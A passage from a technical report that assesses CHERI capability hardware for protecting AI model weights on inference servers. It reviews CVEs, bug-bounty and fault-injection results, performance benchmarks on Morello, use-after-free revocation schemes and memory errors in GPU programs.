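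| CVE-2026-7482 | Ollama, 2026 | Out-of-bounds read | Only if its Go code uses bounded capabilities |

Three of the six vulnerabilities are memory errors. The six are not a random sample, so this ratio is weak evidence about the software as a whole.

The two container flaws are the most worrying for model weights. Each could let an attacker escape from a container to the host, where weight files may be on disk or in memory. In both cases the programs did what their code told them to do, and a capability check doesn't stop a privileged program from loading a library it was told to load. Compartments might limit what the library could reach, but the toolkit needs broad rights over the host to do its job. On a server where customers supply their own containers, fixing the toolkit or running each customer in a separate virtual machine would do more against these two flaws than CHERI.

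Publicly reported incidents at AI companies have even less to do with memory corruption. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database containing chat records and secret keys open to the internet without a password. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data about its API users from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. CHERI on DeepSeek's or OpenAI's servers would have made no difference to either incident. Neither is reported to have involved the theft of model weights. Public cases are also a poor guide to what states do, because an intelligence service that used an unknown kernel flaw would try to hide the attack.

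### From a share of bugs to a share of risk

Suppose an attacker could break into a host through any one of ten flaws, seven of which are memory bugs. Even if CHERI stopped all seven, which is a generous assumption, the attacker could still use any of the other three.

How much the risk falls depends on how good the attacker is at finding flaws. If the attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each flaw, cutting the number of flaws from ten to three lowers the chance of finding at least one from 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) to 27% (1 − 0.9³). If the chance for each flaw is 80%, the same cut lowers it only from near certainty to 99%. The attacker that SL5 is meant to stop is closer to the second case.

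Defenders of CHERI reply that a modern attack often needs several flaws in a row, and that CHERI can break the attack by stopping any one of them. An attacker might need one flaw to run code in the inference server, another to escape its container and a third to control the kernel. If each stage has ten possible flaws, seven of them memory bugs, the chances are as follows.

| Chance of finding each flaw | One flaw needed: without CHERI → with CHERI | Three stages needed: without CHERI → with CHERI |
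|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% → 27% | 28% → 2% |
| 30% | 97% → 66% | 92% → 28% |
| 80% | over 99% → 99% | over 99% → 98% |

The reply holds for attackers of moderate skill, whose chances fall much further when they must chain several flaws together. This requirement does little to stop the strongest attackers, who can replace each flaw CHERI blocks with another. The numbers are also too favorable to CHERI. If it stops only two thirds of memory bugs, about five flaws remain at each stage, and the 2% in the first row becomes 7%. An attacker with an administrator's password may not need a chain.

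Shaw (2026), in *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities*, cites an iPhone attack examined by the security company Kaspersky and says that CHERI would have stopped it at the first exploit, CVE-2023-41990. His slide calls the attack Pegasus, but the analysis it links to covers a different campaign, Operation Triangulation. Shaw works for Codasip, which develops CHERI processors, and gives no test result for this claim. He also concludes from the wider vulnerability data that CHERI's temporal safety needs to improve.

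A slide in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) covers CVE-2023-4863, a heap overflow in Google's image library libwebp that attackers used with the Pegasus spyware. Testers had missed the flaw for years. According to Davis, CHERI stops the overflow with no changes to the library's source code. The developers who ported the surrounding browser did not know about the bug.

### Bugs found by AI systems

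AI systems that quickly find flaws raise an attacker's chance of finding each one, which corresponds to a row further down the table. They also give CHERI's developers new bugs to test the processor against, including kinds that nobody had in mind when designing it.

The clearest test so far is of CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD's kernel that lets an attacker take over a file server remotely. The FreeBSD forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited the 17-year-old bug entirely on its own. CheriBSD contains the same code, so a Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and wrote a program that performs their first step, a buffer overflow on the stack. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that the processor raised a bounds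 violation before the overflow could corrupt any memory.

The attacker can still crash the kernel and force a reboot, so Davis lowers the severity only from critical to high. The test covers a single bug of the kind CHERI handles best. Davis also works for Capabilities Limited, a consultancy where Watson is a director.

Outsiders cannot yet test most of the vulnerabilities that AI models find. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that over 99% of those it had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched, so it was withholding the details. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) describes the security company's March audit of FreeBSD's kernel with Anthropic's older models. The audit produced 39 confirmed findings, three of which became working attacks that gave remote control of the machine. Calif describes the most dangerous subsystem as "full of trusted pointers". CHERI would presumably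 reject a pointer that arrives as network data, because it has no validity tag. However, nobody appears to have published a test of these three attacks on a CHERI machine.

The nearest substitute is a set of 14 memory-safety flaws that DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems in automatic bug-finding and repair, added to nginx, a widely used web server. The organisers did not know about the CHERI version of nginx, and the CHERI team did not know about the contest's bugs, so neither could have chosen the bugs to suit the result. Davis reports that 13 of the flaws could run on CheriBSD. The team analysed these as an attacker would, comparing the ordinary Arm version with the CHERI one, and judged that CHERI mitigated all 13.

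Ten of the 13 vulnerabilities set off a hardware exception or, in the case of a double free on the older CheriBSD release, had no effect. Two of those ten were unlikely to let an attacker run code even on an ordinary Arm processor. The other three were use-after-frees, which did not set off an exception at the faulty access because CheriBSD delays revocation until it has collected a batch of freed memory. The allocator does not reuse the memory in the meantime, so a new object cannot take the old one's place. The team had to study the code around each of these three before calling it safe, and one still leaked some information.

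## Attack experiments on CHERI systems

The bugs in the nginx test were in an ordinary program running on CHERI. An attacker can also look for mistakes in the CHERI system itself, such as the allocator that sets bounds or the kernel that gives out capabilities. The largest public search for such mistakes took place in 2020.

### DARPA's bug bounty

That year DARPA ran a contest to test secure processors it had funded. Its invitation, *FETT BUG BOUNTY*, offered vetted researchers cash for breaking the software that ran on the processors. The contest covered four designs: CHERI, from SRI and Cambridge; Sanctum, from MIT, which runs sensitive code in isolated enclaves; Morpheus, from the University of Michigan, which relies on rapidly changing encryption; and a Lockheed Martin design that used a second processor to watch for anomalies.

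According to DARPA's *FETT*, more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 processors and found ten valid vulnerabilities across all the designs. PortSwigger reports that seven were critical and three were high severity.

The rules favoured the attackers. DARPA supplied programs with known flaws, but it also challenged researchers to write their own vulnerable programs and use them to get past the hardware. DARPA's programme manager told reporters that most of the bug reports came from this challenge (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Someone who writes the program can choose exactly which operations it performs, much like an attacker who has already taken over a process.

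Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top*, a participant's account, describes two successful attacks on CHERI. The researcher studied the processor's definition and the compiler without much success, then turned to the C library's memory allocator. When the allocator enlarged a buffer into free memory next to it, it failed to erase some of its bookkeeping data there. That data could include capabilities to a much larger region of memory, which the program could then use.

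The other flaw was in an operating system kernel function that handled some input and output requests. The function did not check the capability that the program had passed, so a false length made the kernel write past the end of the buffer. Three kernel services shared the function. CHERI lets a kernel avoid this confused deputy problem, but only if every kernel function uses its caller's capability. The researcher writes that the SRI and Cambridge team responded quickly.

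Neither attack broke the processor's rules, so both are consistent with the proofs.

The same researcher also found four vulnerabilities in Sanctum. If DARPA's ten include all six of this researcher's findings, one participant found more than half of the total, which suggests that the result depended heavily on who took part. Nobody found a vulnerability in Morpheus, according to *"Unhackable" MORPHEUS Chip Passes Its First Public Test*. This is weak evidence that Morpheus is the safer design, because DARPA's totals do not show how much time researchers spent on each design. CHERI also gave them a very large amount of open source code to search.

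### AdaCore's tests on Morello and CheriBSD

AdaCore, which sells compilers for the Ada programming language, checked CHERI's security claims for an avionics project funded by the Royal Air Force. Butcher, King and Kliemann (2024) describe the tests in *Security by Default*. They ran attacks on a Morello board without an operating system, then ran the same attacks on an ordinary Arm processor to confirm that they worked without CHERI.

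| Attempt | Ordinary Arm processor | Morello |
|---|---|---|
| Run code placed on the stack | Succeeded | Permission fault |
| Modify the program's own code | Succeeded | Sealed-capability fault |
| Overflow a stack buffer to change a return address | Succeeded with Ada's checks off | Bounds fault |
| Alter a function pointer, then call it | Succeeded | Tag fault |

These tests concern return-oriented programming, in which an attacker overwrites return addresses to chain together fragments of the program's existing code. Butcher and colleagues also considered an attacker who has already corrupted the stack once, which CHERI would normally prevent. This attacker still has to supply a valid sealed capability as the new return address, and cannot make one by writing bytes. They judged such an attack "very unlikely, if not impossible" to succeed.

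A handful of small programs, written by the testers themselves, cannot establish that judgement. The tests did not cover use-after-free, because the Ada runtime did not yet protect against it. They also used only pure-capability code, and Butcher and colleagues warn that security arguments are harder to make for hybrid code, in which some pointers have no bounds.

AdaCore obtained a more persuasive result by accident when it ran its existing test suites on Morello. CHERI exposed a bug in an unreleased version of the company's compiler, which reserved too little memory for certain objects. The same suites had passed on ordinary processors, and two widely used tools for finding memory errors, Valgrind and AddressSanitizer, had also missed the bug.

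Kliemann's *CheriBSD* describes later tests with an operating system. CHERI again stopped a return-oriented exploit. However, a malicious library could follow capabilities it found on the stack to gain more access than the program had meant to give it. When Kliemann's team switched on CheriBSD's library compartments, the library could no longer find a capability that led outside its own compartment.

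An inference server loads many third-party libraries, and a state could plant code in one of them. Library compartments might contain that code, but they could not stop it from using capabilities that the program passes to it. For example, a mathematics library that multiplies by the weights on the CPU needs a capability to them, so code planted there could read the weights.

### Physical faults

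The proofs assume that the hardware works as specified. An attacker with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or control of the power supply may be able to flip a stored bit or make the processor skip a check. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis submitted in July 2026, Eva Sophia Schreyer modified an emulator of a pure-capability CHERI-RISC-V machine to cause such faults at chosen moments. She then attacked small vulnerable programs running on it.

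| Attack | Bit flips needed | What the flips damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Forged pointer | 1 | Validity tag |
| Buffer overflow | 1 | Bounds |
| Change to nearby data | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirected execution, with a usable code capability available | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirected execution, without one | 2 | Bounds and tag |
| Use-after-free | 1 | Record of freed memory |
| Multi-step data attack designed for 32-bit machines | Failed | |

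None of these attacks worked without a fault. When the emulated processor skipped checks instead, the attacks needed at least one fault, and the exact number depended on the program's memory layout.

The use-after-free result is the most worrying for revocation. The software that revokes stale capabilities checks a record whose bits mark freed memory. After one bit in that record flipped, a stale capability survived revocation and the allocator reused the memory, so the program could reach two objects at the same addresses.

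The multi-step attack failed partly because capabilities are large. The attacker's input could be at most 1,023 bytes, but two of the arrays it had to overwrite took up 1,056 bytes with 16-byte pointers. Schreyer estimated that even on a 32-bit CHERI machine, where the input would fit, the attack would need at least eight more faults to restore validity tags.

The counts in the table are minimums. Schreyer had the programs' source code, left address randomisation off and placed every fault exactly where she wanted. A real laser might hit neighbouring bits, and using one usually requires opening the chip's packaging, which is difficult inside a guarded datacenter.

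Rowhammer is a more plausible threat to a server because the attacker needs no physical access. Software reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. It is less precise than a laser, and server memory normally has error correction that repairs single flips. The emulator did not model error correction. Schreyer recommends it for tags and for the record of freed memory, but did not test how well it would work.

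Physical attackers can also read data as it travels between the processor and main memory. *CHERI-Crypt* (Jackson, Jiang and Oswald, 2025) extends a small 32-bit CHERI processor to encrypt the memory behind sealed capabilities. Encrypting and running a small test program took 626 extra clock cycles, and the design needed about 3.5 times more logic and registers than the base processor. The design does not defend against injected faults or timing leaks.

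### Attacks that obey the capability rules

Some attacks work even if the hardware has no faults and every capability has the bounds its programmer intended.

Confused deputy attacks are still possible. Suppose the model runner in the inference server offers a function that exports the model to a chosen destination. An attacker who controls the request parser can call that function, and the runner will read the weights with its own capability, so every check passes. No processor extension can decide whether the export should be allowed, so the designer has to prevent the parser from calling such functions.

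*Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) reports on 15 teams that ported defence software to Morello over 12 months. It lists five kinds of potential vulnerability that bad configuration could add to a CHERI system: state leaks, memory leaks, use-after-free errors, unsafe defaults and an unstable toolchain.

Overflows inside a single object also remain possible. If a program stores a client's name and a flag marking administrators in one structure, a name that is too long can overwrite the flag. CHERI's compiler has an optional mode that narrows a pointer to a single field. Some C programs use a pointer to one field to find the rest of the structure, and these must be changed to run in this mode.

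#### Uninitialised memory

Reads of uninitialised memory also stay in bounds. According to Gülmez and colleagues, Microsoft's analysis of its 2019 vulnerabilities found that CHERI's default protection would have stopped 31%, partial use-after-free protection another 24%, and protection against uninitialised reads at least 12% more. These add up to the two thirds that Microsoft credited to CHERI combined with other mitigations.

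The usual remedy for reads of uninitialized memory is for compilers and allocators to fill memory with zeros. Gülmez and colleagues propose "conditional capabilities" instead. A capability to a new buffer at first allows only writes. As the program fills the buffer, the processor moves a marker stored in the capability, and the program can read only the part it has already written. Reading beyond the marker causes an exception.

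A CHERI extension that detects reads of uninitialised memory was tested on more than 1,000 uninitialised-variable programs from Juliet, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. It detected every vulnerable read and raised six false alarms (about 1%), all for harmless reads of uninitialised memory. A large server program may contain many more such reads, so its false-alarm rate could be higher. On a small benchmark, the extension slowed a CHERI processor by about 3.5%.

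#### Timing and speculation

Correct programs can reveal secrets through how long they take. For example, a bit of an encryption key may determine which of two table entries a program reads. The processor caches that entry, and another program on the same processor may be able to work out which one it was by timing its own memory accesses. Neither program uses an invalid capability. As with over-reads, the likelier target is a key rather than the weights.

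*BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez et al., 2025) adds "blinded capabilities" for secret data. When a program loads data through one, the processor marks the register as secret, and the mark spreads to anything computed from it. If the program then tries to use a marked value as an address or to decide a branch, the processor raises an exception, so the programmer can find a leak that would otherwise go unnoticed.

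The extension slowed a prototype CHERI processor, built on a reprogrammable chip, by 1.5% on average. The slowdown was 23.5% compared with a processor that had neither CHERI nor the extension, so most of it came from CHERI itself on that prototype. The design does not cover attacks through devices that read memory directly, such as GPUs.

Speculative execution causes another kind of leak. A program may check whether a client is allowed to see a record before loading it. To save time, the processor may predict that the check will succeed and load the record early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the access remain in the cache. Capability bounds do not prevent this leak because the program has a valid capability to the record.

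ElAtali and colleagues cite earlier work that hardened CHERI against speculative attacks, but note that this hardening does not stop ordinary timing leaks. They expect blinded capabilities to help with both, because speculative attacks usually rely on timing to extract data. Anyone planning a CHERI server would still need to know how much either protection slows a server-class chip.

### How much a failed attack proves

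The 13,000 hours in DARPA's contest amount to about six and a half person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, divided among four designs. An SL5 attacker with 1,000 people could match that in less than two working days.

Few attackers outside such contests have had a reason to study CHERI. Criminals and intelligence services concentrate on the systems their targets use, and Morello is a research prototype. We should therefore expect almost no exploits against it in the wild, whether or not it has serious flaws.

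Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a CHERI kernel contains a flaw a state could exploit, and that a contest like DARPA's would find such a flaw, if one exists, one time in ten. If the contest finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

Successful attacks are stronger evidence than failed ones. In 2020 one person found two ways to bypass CHERI within about three months, while spending part of that time on another design. Both exploited flaws in software that creates or handles capabilities, and a GPU host would have much more of that software than the system DARPA tested.

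## Speed, memory cost and use-after-free protection on prototype processors

On the Morello prototype, some pure-capability programs run slightly faster than ordinary code and others take more than twice as long. The difference depends mostly on how many pointers a program handles. The checks themselves add little overhead. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) found no sign that reading memory through a capability is slower. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture* (Watson, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports that Arm fitted the checks into a core that runs at 2.5 GHz, and that the cores and their caches grew by less than 6%.

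### Where the costs come from

Most of the overhead comes from the size of a capability. Suppose a server keeps its waiting requests in a linked list, and each entry holds an 8-byte request number and an 8-byte pointer to the next entry. An entry takes 16 bytes, so four fit in a 64-byte cache line, the unit in which a processor moves data between main memory and its caches. With capabilities, the pointer takes 16 bytes and must start at an address that is a multiple of 16, so the entry grows to 32 bytes and only two fit. A 1 MB cache then holds 32,768 entries instead of 65,536, and the processor accesses the much slower main memory more often.

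Tags also take up memory. Each 128 bits of memory needs a one-bit tag, an overhead of 0.78%. A host with 1 TB (1,024 GB) of memory therefore uses 8 GB for tags, whatever the memory contains.

Tags also cause traffic between cores. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) had one thread on Morello write capabilities while three others read them. Each tag write made the other cores discard their copy of the whole cache line and fetch it again, and throughput dropped sharply. Server programs that pass pointers between threads often share capabilities this way. In the worst case, a queue shared between threads took nearly ten times as long per operation, though the slowdown fell to 149% when more threads competed for it.

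Pure-capability code also needs extra instructions, chiefly to set bounds on new pointers, but these are a small part of the total. The programs that Meignan--Masson and colleagues compiled contained about 17,000 bounds-setting instructions, against 660,000 existing instructions that the compiler had switched to capability versions. An optional mode that narrows pointers to single fields, to stop overflows inside an object, made no measurable difference in their small tests. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* reports that calls through a capability took just under 10% longer and that code needed an extra lookup to obtain a capability with tight bounds.

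### Why weights are cheap to protect

CHERI makes pointers larger, but not numeric data such as model weights. If a model has 140 GB of weights in 1,000 tensors and the host keeps one pointer to each tensor, capabilities add 8 bytes per pointer, or 8 KB in total. The tags for the weights take up another 1.1 GB. Copying a tensor moves the same number of bytes as before, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no notable overhead for large copies.

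The only direct test with a language model is consistent with this arithmetic. In *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, Sun, Singer and Wang (2025) ran LLaMA.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary processors, on a Morello board. Processing a short prompt and generating 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model took 478 seconds with ordinary code and 484 seconds with pure-capability code, or 1.3% longer. Matrix multiplication alone ran about 1.3% faster with pure-capability code.

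That result is less useful for a GPU host than it looks, because the GPUs do the matrix multiplication there. The CPU parses requests, schedules them and keeps track of memory, which involves many more pointers than matrix multiplication does.

### Twenty programs on a Morello board

Sun and colleagues at Leeds and Glasgow, who are outside the Cambridge team that develops CHERI, measured 20 programs. They used the processor's performance counters to find what stalled each one.

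| Program | Task | Change in run time | Change with the branch workaround | Memory accesses that move capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA.cpp | Matrix multiplication | −1.3% | −1.4% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA.cpp | Text generation | +1.3% | +1.2% | 0.3% |
| xz | Compression | +6% | +6% | 15% |
| deepsjeng | Chess | +17% | +9% | 31% |
| SQLite | Database | +61% | +55% | 49% |
| omnetpp | Network simulation | +87% | +74% | 65% |
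| xalancbmk | XML conversion | +104% | +45% | 72% |
| QuickJS | JavaScript interpreter | +166% | Not measured | 60% |

The slowdown rises roughly with the share of memory accesses that move capabilities. QuickJS slows down more than its share suggests because the test ran more than 18,000 short scripts in a row, each of which created and destroyed many small objects. The run time rose from 22.5 to 59.9 seconds, which is 2.66 times as long. The paper's abstract reports the highest overhead as "1.65×" because it counts only the increase.

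QuickJS has the worst result and is also the closest of these programs to a Python interpreter. Much inference software, including vLLM, is written in Python, so a benchmark of vLLM on a CHERI processor would be more informative about a GPU host than anything in the table.

### How much of the slowdown is Morello's

Arm had 12 months to design Morello, so it added capabilities to an existing core, the Neoverse N1, and left most of it unchanged. Watson and colleagues tried to separate the overhead of CHERI itself from the overhead of this shortcut. They ran seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite, on copies of the Morello design in FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), and removed one bottleneck at a time.

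| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 28.0% |
| With a workaround for branch prediction | 15.0% |
| Also with faster capability stores | 7.4% |
| Also with a longer store queue | 5.7% |
| Ordinary code with pointers padded to 128 bits | 1.8–3.0% |

The first bottleneck is in branch prediction, in which the processor guesses where a program will jump next. Morello can predict the address of the next instruction but not the new bounds of the program counter capability, so it stalls when code in one library calls code in another. The workaround gives the program counter the same wide bounds throughout, but this weakens the protection, so it is only for measurement.

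The second bottleneck comes from a check that revocation needs. Storing a capability can raise an exception that depends on the value stored. The N1 can't handle this efficiently, so it waits for the data before it translates the address. Newer Arm cores already handle a similar case for memory tagging. The third bottleneck is the queue of pending writes, which Arm sized for 64-bit pointers, so a pair of capabilities takes two places instead of one.

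For the last row, Watson and colleagues compiled ordinary code with padding around each pointer. This reproduces most of CHERI's memory footprint while using only the mature parts of the processor. They treat the resulting overhead of 1.8–3.0% as the best estimate for a well-optimised CHERI chip.

That estimate is probably too low for a server. Padded code does not set bounds, and the compiler did not widen the registers that functions save on the stack. The seven programs were ones that ran without changes, and they used a smaller set of inputs because the FPGAs were slow. Watson and colleagues do report lower overheads on the real chip with larger inputs, but the estimate also assumes that Arm or another manufacturer would solve every problem they found.

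SQLite's slowdown is far above the average. The branch workaround reduces it only from 61% to 55%. If the two improvements to stores helped SQLite as much as they helped SPECint, a slowdown of about 21% would remain. Nobody has measured this, but a slowdown in the tens of percent seems more likely than 3% for a program in which half the memory accesses involve pointers.

Benchmarks are starting to appear for a second design, Codasip's X730, a four-core 64-bit CHERI processor that also runs on an FPGA for now (Shaw, 2026, *CHERI performance (continued...)*). Results from several designs would make it easier to distinguish Morello's faults from those of CHERI itself.

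### Databases and other server programs

Meignan--Masson and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, compiled whole databases for Morello under Linux.

| Database | Change with CHERI |
|---|---|
| Redis (key-value store in memory) | 5% overhead |
| LevelDB (key-value store), data in memory | 53% overhead |
| LevelDB, data on disk | 48% overhead |
| SQLite, simulated shop transactions | Within measurement error |
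| LadyBugDB (graph database) | Negligible |

LevelDB slows down because it holds recent writes in a skip list, where each entry has several pointers to later entries, so every insertion updates many pointers. Redis also depends on pointers, but the test used a single client and the server spent much of its time on other work, so a busier Redis server might slow down more. Memory use rose by up to 66% for Redis and LevelDB and hardly at all for SQLite and LadyBugDB, which mostly use integers to link their data.

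The two SQLite results, 61% and no measurable change, are compatible, but neither applies to SQLite in general. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark that exercises only the database engine. The Munich test measured complete transactions, which probably spend much of their time outside the engine.

For comparison, memory tagging slowed Redis by 1% and LevelDB by 7% on a commercial Arm server, compared with the same server without tagging. It also missed 12% of the use-after-frees in the Munich team's tests.

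A GPU server slows down proportionally less than its CPU does. Suppose the CPU spends 2 milliseconds choosing the next batch of requests, and the GPUs then work on it for 50 milliseconds. If CHERI makes the CPU's part take 60% longer, the whole step takes 53.2 milliseconds instead of 52, an increase of 2.3%. The loss is larger if the GPUs often wait for the CPU. An operator could also buy more CPU cores, which are cheap compared with GPUs, but extra cores do not speed up work that must run in sequence.

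### Revocation, step by step

The Munich figures leave out protection against use-after-free, because Linux on Morello does not have revocation. CheriBSD does. When the request handler in the earlier example frees its 4,096-byte buffer, the logging routine still holds a valid capability to it, and other copies could be anywhere in the program's memory. CHERI keeps no list of copies, so software has to search for them. CheriBSD's scheme, Cornucopia, works as follows:

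1. The allocator puts the freed buffer in quarantine, where no new request can use it, and marks its addresses in a bitmap.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, the kernel sweeps the program's memory. The tags show which 16-byte units hold capabilities.
3. The kernel looks up each capability in the bitmap. If it points to quarantined memory, the kernel clears its tag. It does the same for capabilities in registers and for those the kernel itself holds for the program.
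4. The allocator can now reuse the buffer, because no working capability to its old contents remains.

The original Cornucopia had to pause the whole program at the end of each sweep. Its successor, Cornucopia Reloaded, avoids most of the pause by marking each memory page to show whether the current sweep has reached it. If the program loads a capability from a page that the sweep has not reached, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel cleans that page first.

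Large weight files should add little work to a sweep, because Morello's page tables can track which pages have received capabilities and the kernel can skip pages that hold only numbers. Quarantine is more of a problem for a host that loads weights. CheriBSD's allocator lets freed buffers waiting for a sweep grow to a quarter of the allocated memory, so a program with 100 GB on its heap could have 25 GB in quarantine.

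Cornucopia guarantees that a stale capability never reaches a new object. The logging routine cannot read the administrator's password, because the allocator does not reuse the buffer for the administrator's request until a sweep has revoked the old capability. Until that sweep, the routine can still read the buffer's old contents. If the freed buffer had held weights on their way to the GPU, an attacker with a stale capability could read them during that time.

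### PICASSO

In *PICASSO*, Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026) propose a hardware change that closes this gap. Each heap allocation gets a number, called a colour, which the processor stores in the capability's object-type field. A separate table holds one bit per colour to show whether that colour is still valid.

Suppose the allocator gives the request buffer colour 7. The handler's capability and the logging routine's copy of it both carry that number. When the handler frees the buffer, the allocator changes the bit for colour 7 to invalid. When the logging routine next reads the buffer, the processor looks up colour 7, finds it invalid and raises an exception. The allocator can reuse the buffer at once, under colour 8, without quarantine.

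There are about two million colours (2²¹), and the table takes 256 KB per program. A program needs a sweep only when it is running out of colours, to clear old capabilities so that their colours can be reused.

Gülmez and colleagues tested PICASSO on a single-core CHERI-RISC-V processor in an FPGA and compared it with CheriBSD's allocator, which uses the Cornucopia Reloaded design. All the overheads are in addition to the overhead of pure-capability code.

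| Test | Cornucopia Reloaded | PICASSO |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU2006, average run time | +11% | +5% |
| SPEC CPU2006, average memory | +34% | +8% |
| omnetpp, run time | +268% | +38% |
| SQLite, average run time | +11% | +8% |
| SQLite, memory | +99% | None observed |
| PostgreSQL, transactions per second | −23% | −6% |
| gRPC, requests per second | −16% | −3% |

Omnetpp makes about 130 million allocations, which led to 2,792 sweeps under Cornucopia and 76 under PICASSO. For a server, the slowest requests may matter more than the average. In the test of gRPC, a widely used system for calls between servers, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 3.7 times as long with Cornucopia and 5% longer with PICASSO.

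Cornucopia slows programs more on a single-core processor, because its sweep and the program compete for the same core. With two cores, its average slowdown on SPEC fell from 11% to 8%, and its slowdown on omnetpp fell from 268% to 90%. A server processor with dozens of cores could run sweeps on an idle core, so PICASSO's advantage there would probably be smaller.

PICASSO also caught every use-after-free and double free in the Juliet collection. Cornucopia in its default setting caught all the double frees but none of the use-after-frees. The risk is smaller than this result suggests, because a read of old data counts as a failure in these tests even though no new object is at risk.

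PICASSO's main limit is the number of colours. A database with ten million separately allocated records on the heap would need five times as many colours as PICASSO has. An inference server is less likely to run out, but the number of colours depends on the processor's capability format, and RISC-V's draft CHERI format has room for only 262,144. PICASSO's extra table lookups also slowed CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, by 4–6% even when the program did not use colours.

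### FRESCO and the stack

Neither scheme covers the stack, where a function keeps its local variables. Suppose the request parser copies a header into a local array, saves a pointer to the array in a global table, and returns. The next function that runs uses the same stack memory, perhaps for an encryption key. Anyone who later reads the header through the table gets the key. Earlier work on CHERI left out this kind of bug, called a use-after-return, as rare and hard to exploit.

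In *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, August 2026), the stack pointer gets a new colour each time a function starts, and that colour becomes invalid when the function returns. Pointers to the function's local variables have the same colour, so if a parser stores one in a global table, that pointer stops working as soon as the parser returns.

Functions start and return far more often than programs allocate memory, so two million colours would run out quickly if every call used one. FRESCO's compiler therefore gives colours only to functions whose local pointers could outlive them. The hardware also divides memory into segments, each with its own two million colours, which raises PICASSO's limit for the heap as well.

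| | Cornucopia Reloaded | PICASSO | FRESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale heap pointer fails | After the next sweep | When the program frees the memory | When the program frees the memory |
| Stale stack pointer fails | Not covered | Not covered | When the function returns |
| Average SPEC slowdown | 11% | 5% | About 4% |
| Slowdown on databases | SQLite 11%, PostgreSQL 23% | SQLite 8%, PostgreSQL 6% | SQLite and PostgreSQL about 10–14% |

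FRESCO's figures come from separate tests and include stack protection, so the columns are only roughly comparable. PICASSO and FRESCO come from largely the same group, at Ericsson and several universities. Both exist only in emulators and on FPGAs, while Cornucopia Reloaded already runs on Morello boards.

All three depend on the allocator to signal when memory is free, so they miss reuse inside a machine-learning framework's memory pool unless someone adapts the pool code. None stops a program from reading ordinary data left in uninitialised memory or protects against leaks through speculative execution. They also don't protect the kernel's own heap, so use-after-free bugs in the kernel part of a GPU driver aren't covered.

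## Prototypes that extend capabilities to GPUs and other accelerators

All of these measurements are for programs running on the CPU. The CPU's capability checks do not cover GPUs, network cards and other devices that access main memory directly.

### Devices that bypass the CPU

Suppose the inference server keeps its capability to the request buffer in main memory, as 16 bytes plus a tag. A compromised device overwrites the 16 bytes with a capability whose much higher upper bound covers the mapped weights. If the tag stayed set, the request parser would load the forged capability, and the CPU would let the parser read the weights. The monotonicity proofs would not rule this out, because they cover only the instructions the CPU runs.

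Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* that Morello prevents accelerators from writing valid capabilities. A device may still be able to overwrite a capability's 16 bytes, but the result has no tag. An attacker can therefore crash the server this way but cannot forge a pointer.

Ordinary data has no such protection. A device can read a key or a page of weights wherever the IOMMU allows it to, and the IOMMU works in whole pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. If the GPU driver opens a 1,000-byte buffer to the GPU, the other 3,096 bytes of that page are open too. Software can give each buffer its own pages, but this wastes memory when buffers are small. Large buffers need many entries in the IOMMU's tables, about 34 million for 140 GB of weights at 4,096 bytes each. Larger pages reduce that number but make the protection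 coarser. Cheng and colleagues also mention that an IOMMU can be slow to withdraw access, which may leave a device able to reach memory the host has already freed.

### Memory errors in GPU programs

Programmers usually write GPU programs in C++ dialects such as NVIDIA's CUDA, which do not check bounds. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU programs from standard benchmark suites, as well as researchers who used overflows on GPUs to run their own code. An error in a GPU program can also reach the host, because one of NVIDIA's compilers lets GPU code use the memory of the CPU process that started it.

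Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs*, found 45 out-of-bounds errors, 30 of them previously unreported, in 20 CUDA programs. NVIDIA's own checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, did not report any of the 45. It monitors a program as it runs, so it can catch only errors that happen during the test, and many of the 45 happen only with particular inputs.

One of the programs simulates fluids. It always starts 256 threads per block of work, and the threads read from an array whose size depends on the user's input. If the user sets two of the inputs to 1, the array has 24 elements, but the threads read positions up to 255. A capability with the right bounds would stop any read at position 24 or beyond, whether or not anyone had tested that input. Before the program runs, Ghosh and colleagues' tool, SCuBA, compares the code that sets the array's size with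 the code that calculates the positions, and looks for any input that would put a position outside the array.

CHERI would miss some of the other errors unless programmers changed their code. When programmers don't know in advance how much fast on-chip memory a CUDA program needs, they can request only one buffer there, so they divide it among several arrays. An overflow from one array into the next stays inside the buffer's bounds. Memory pools on the CPU have the same problem.

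These counts come from research programs, benchmarks and open-source libraries, and nobody has shown that any of the errors leaks model weights. The errors that depend on input still matter for an inference service, where strangers choose the length and content of each request.

### CHERI-SIMT: capabilities inside a GPU core

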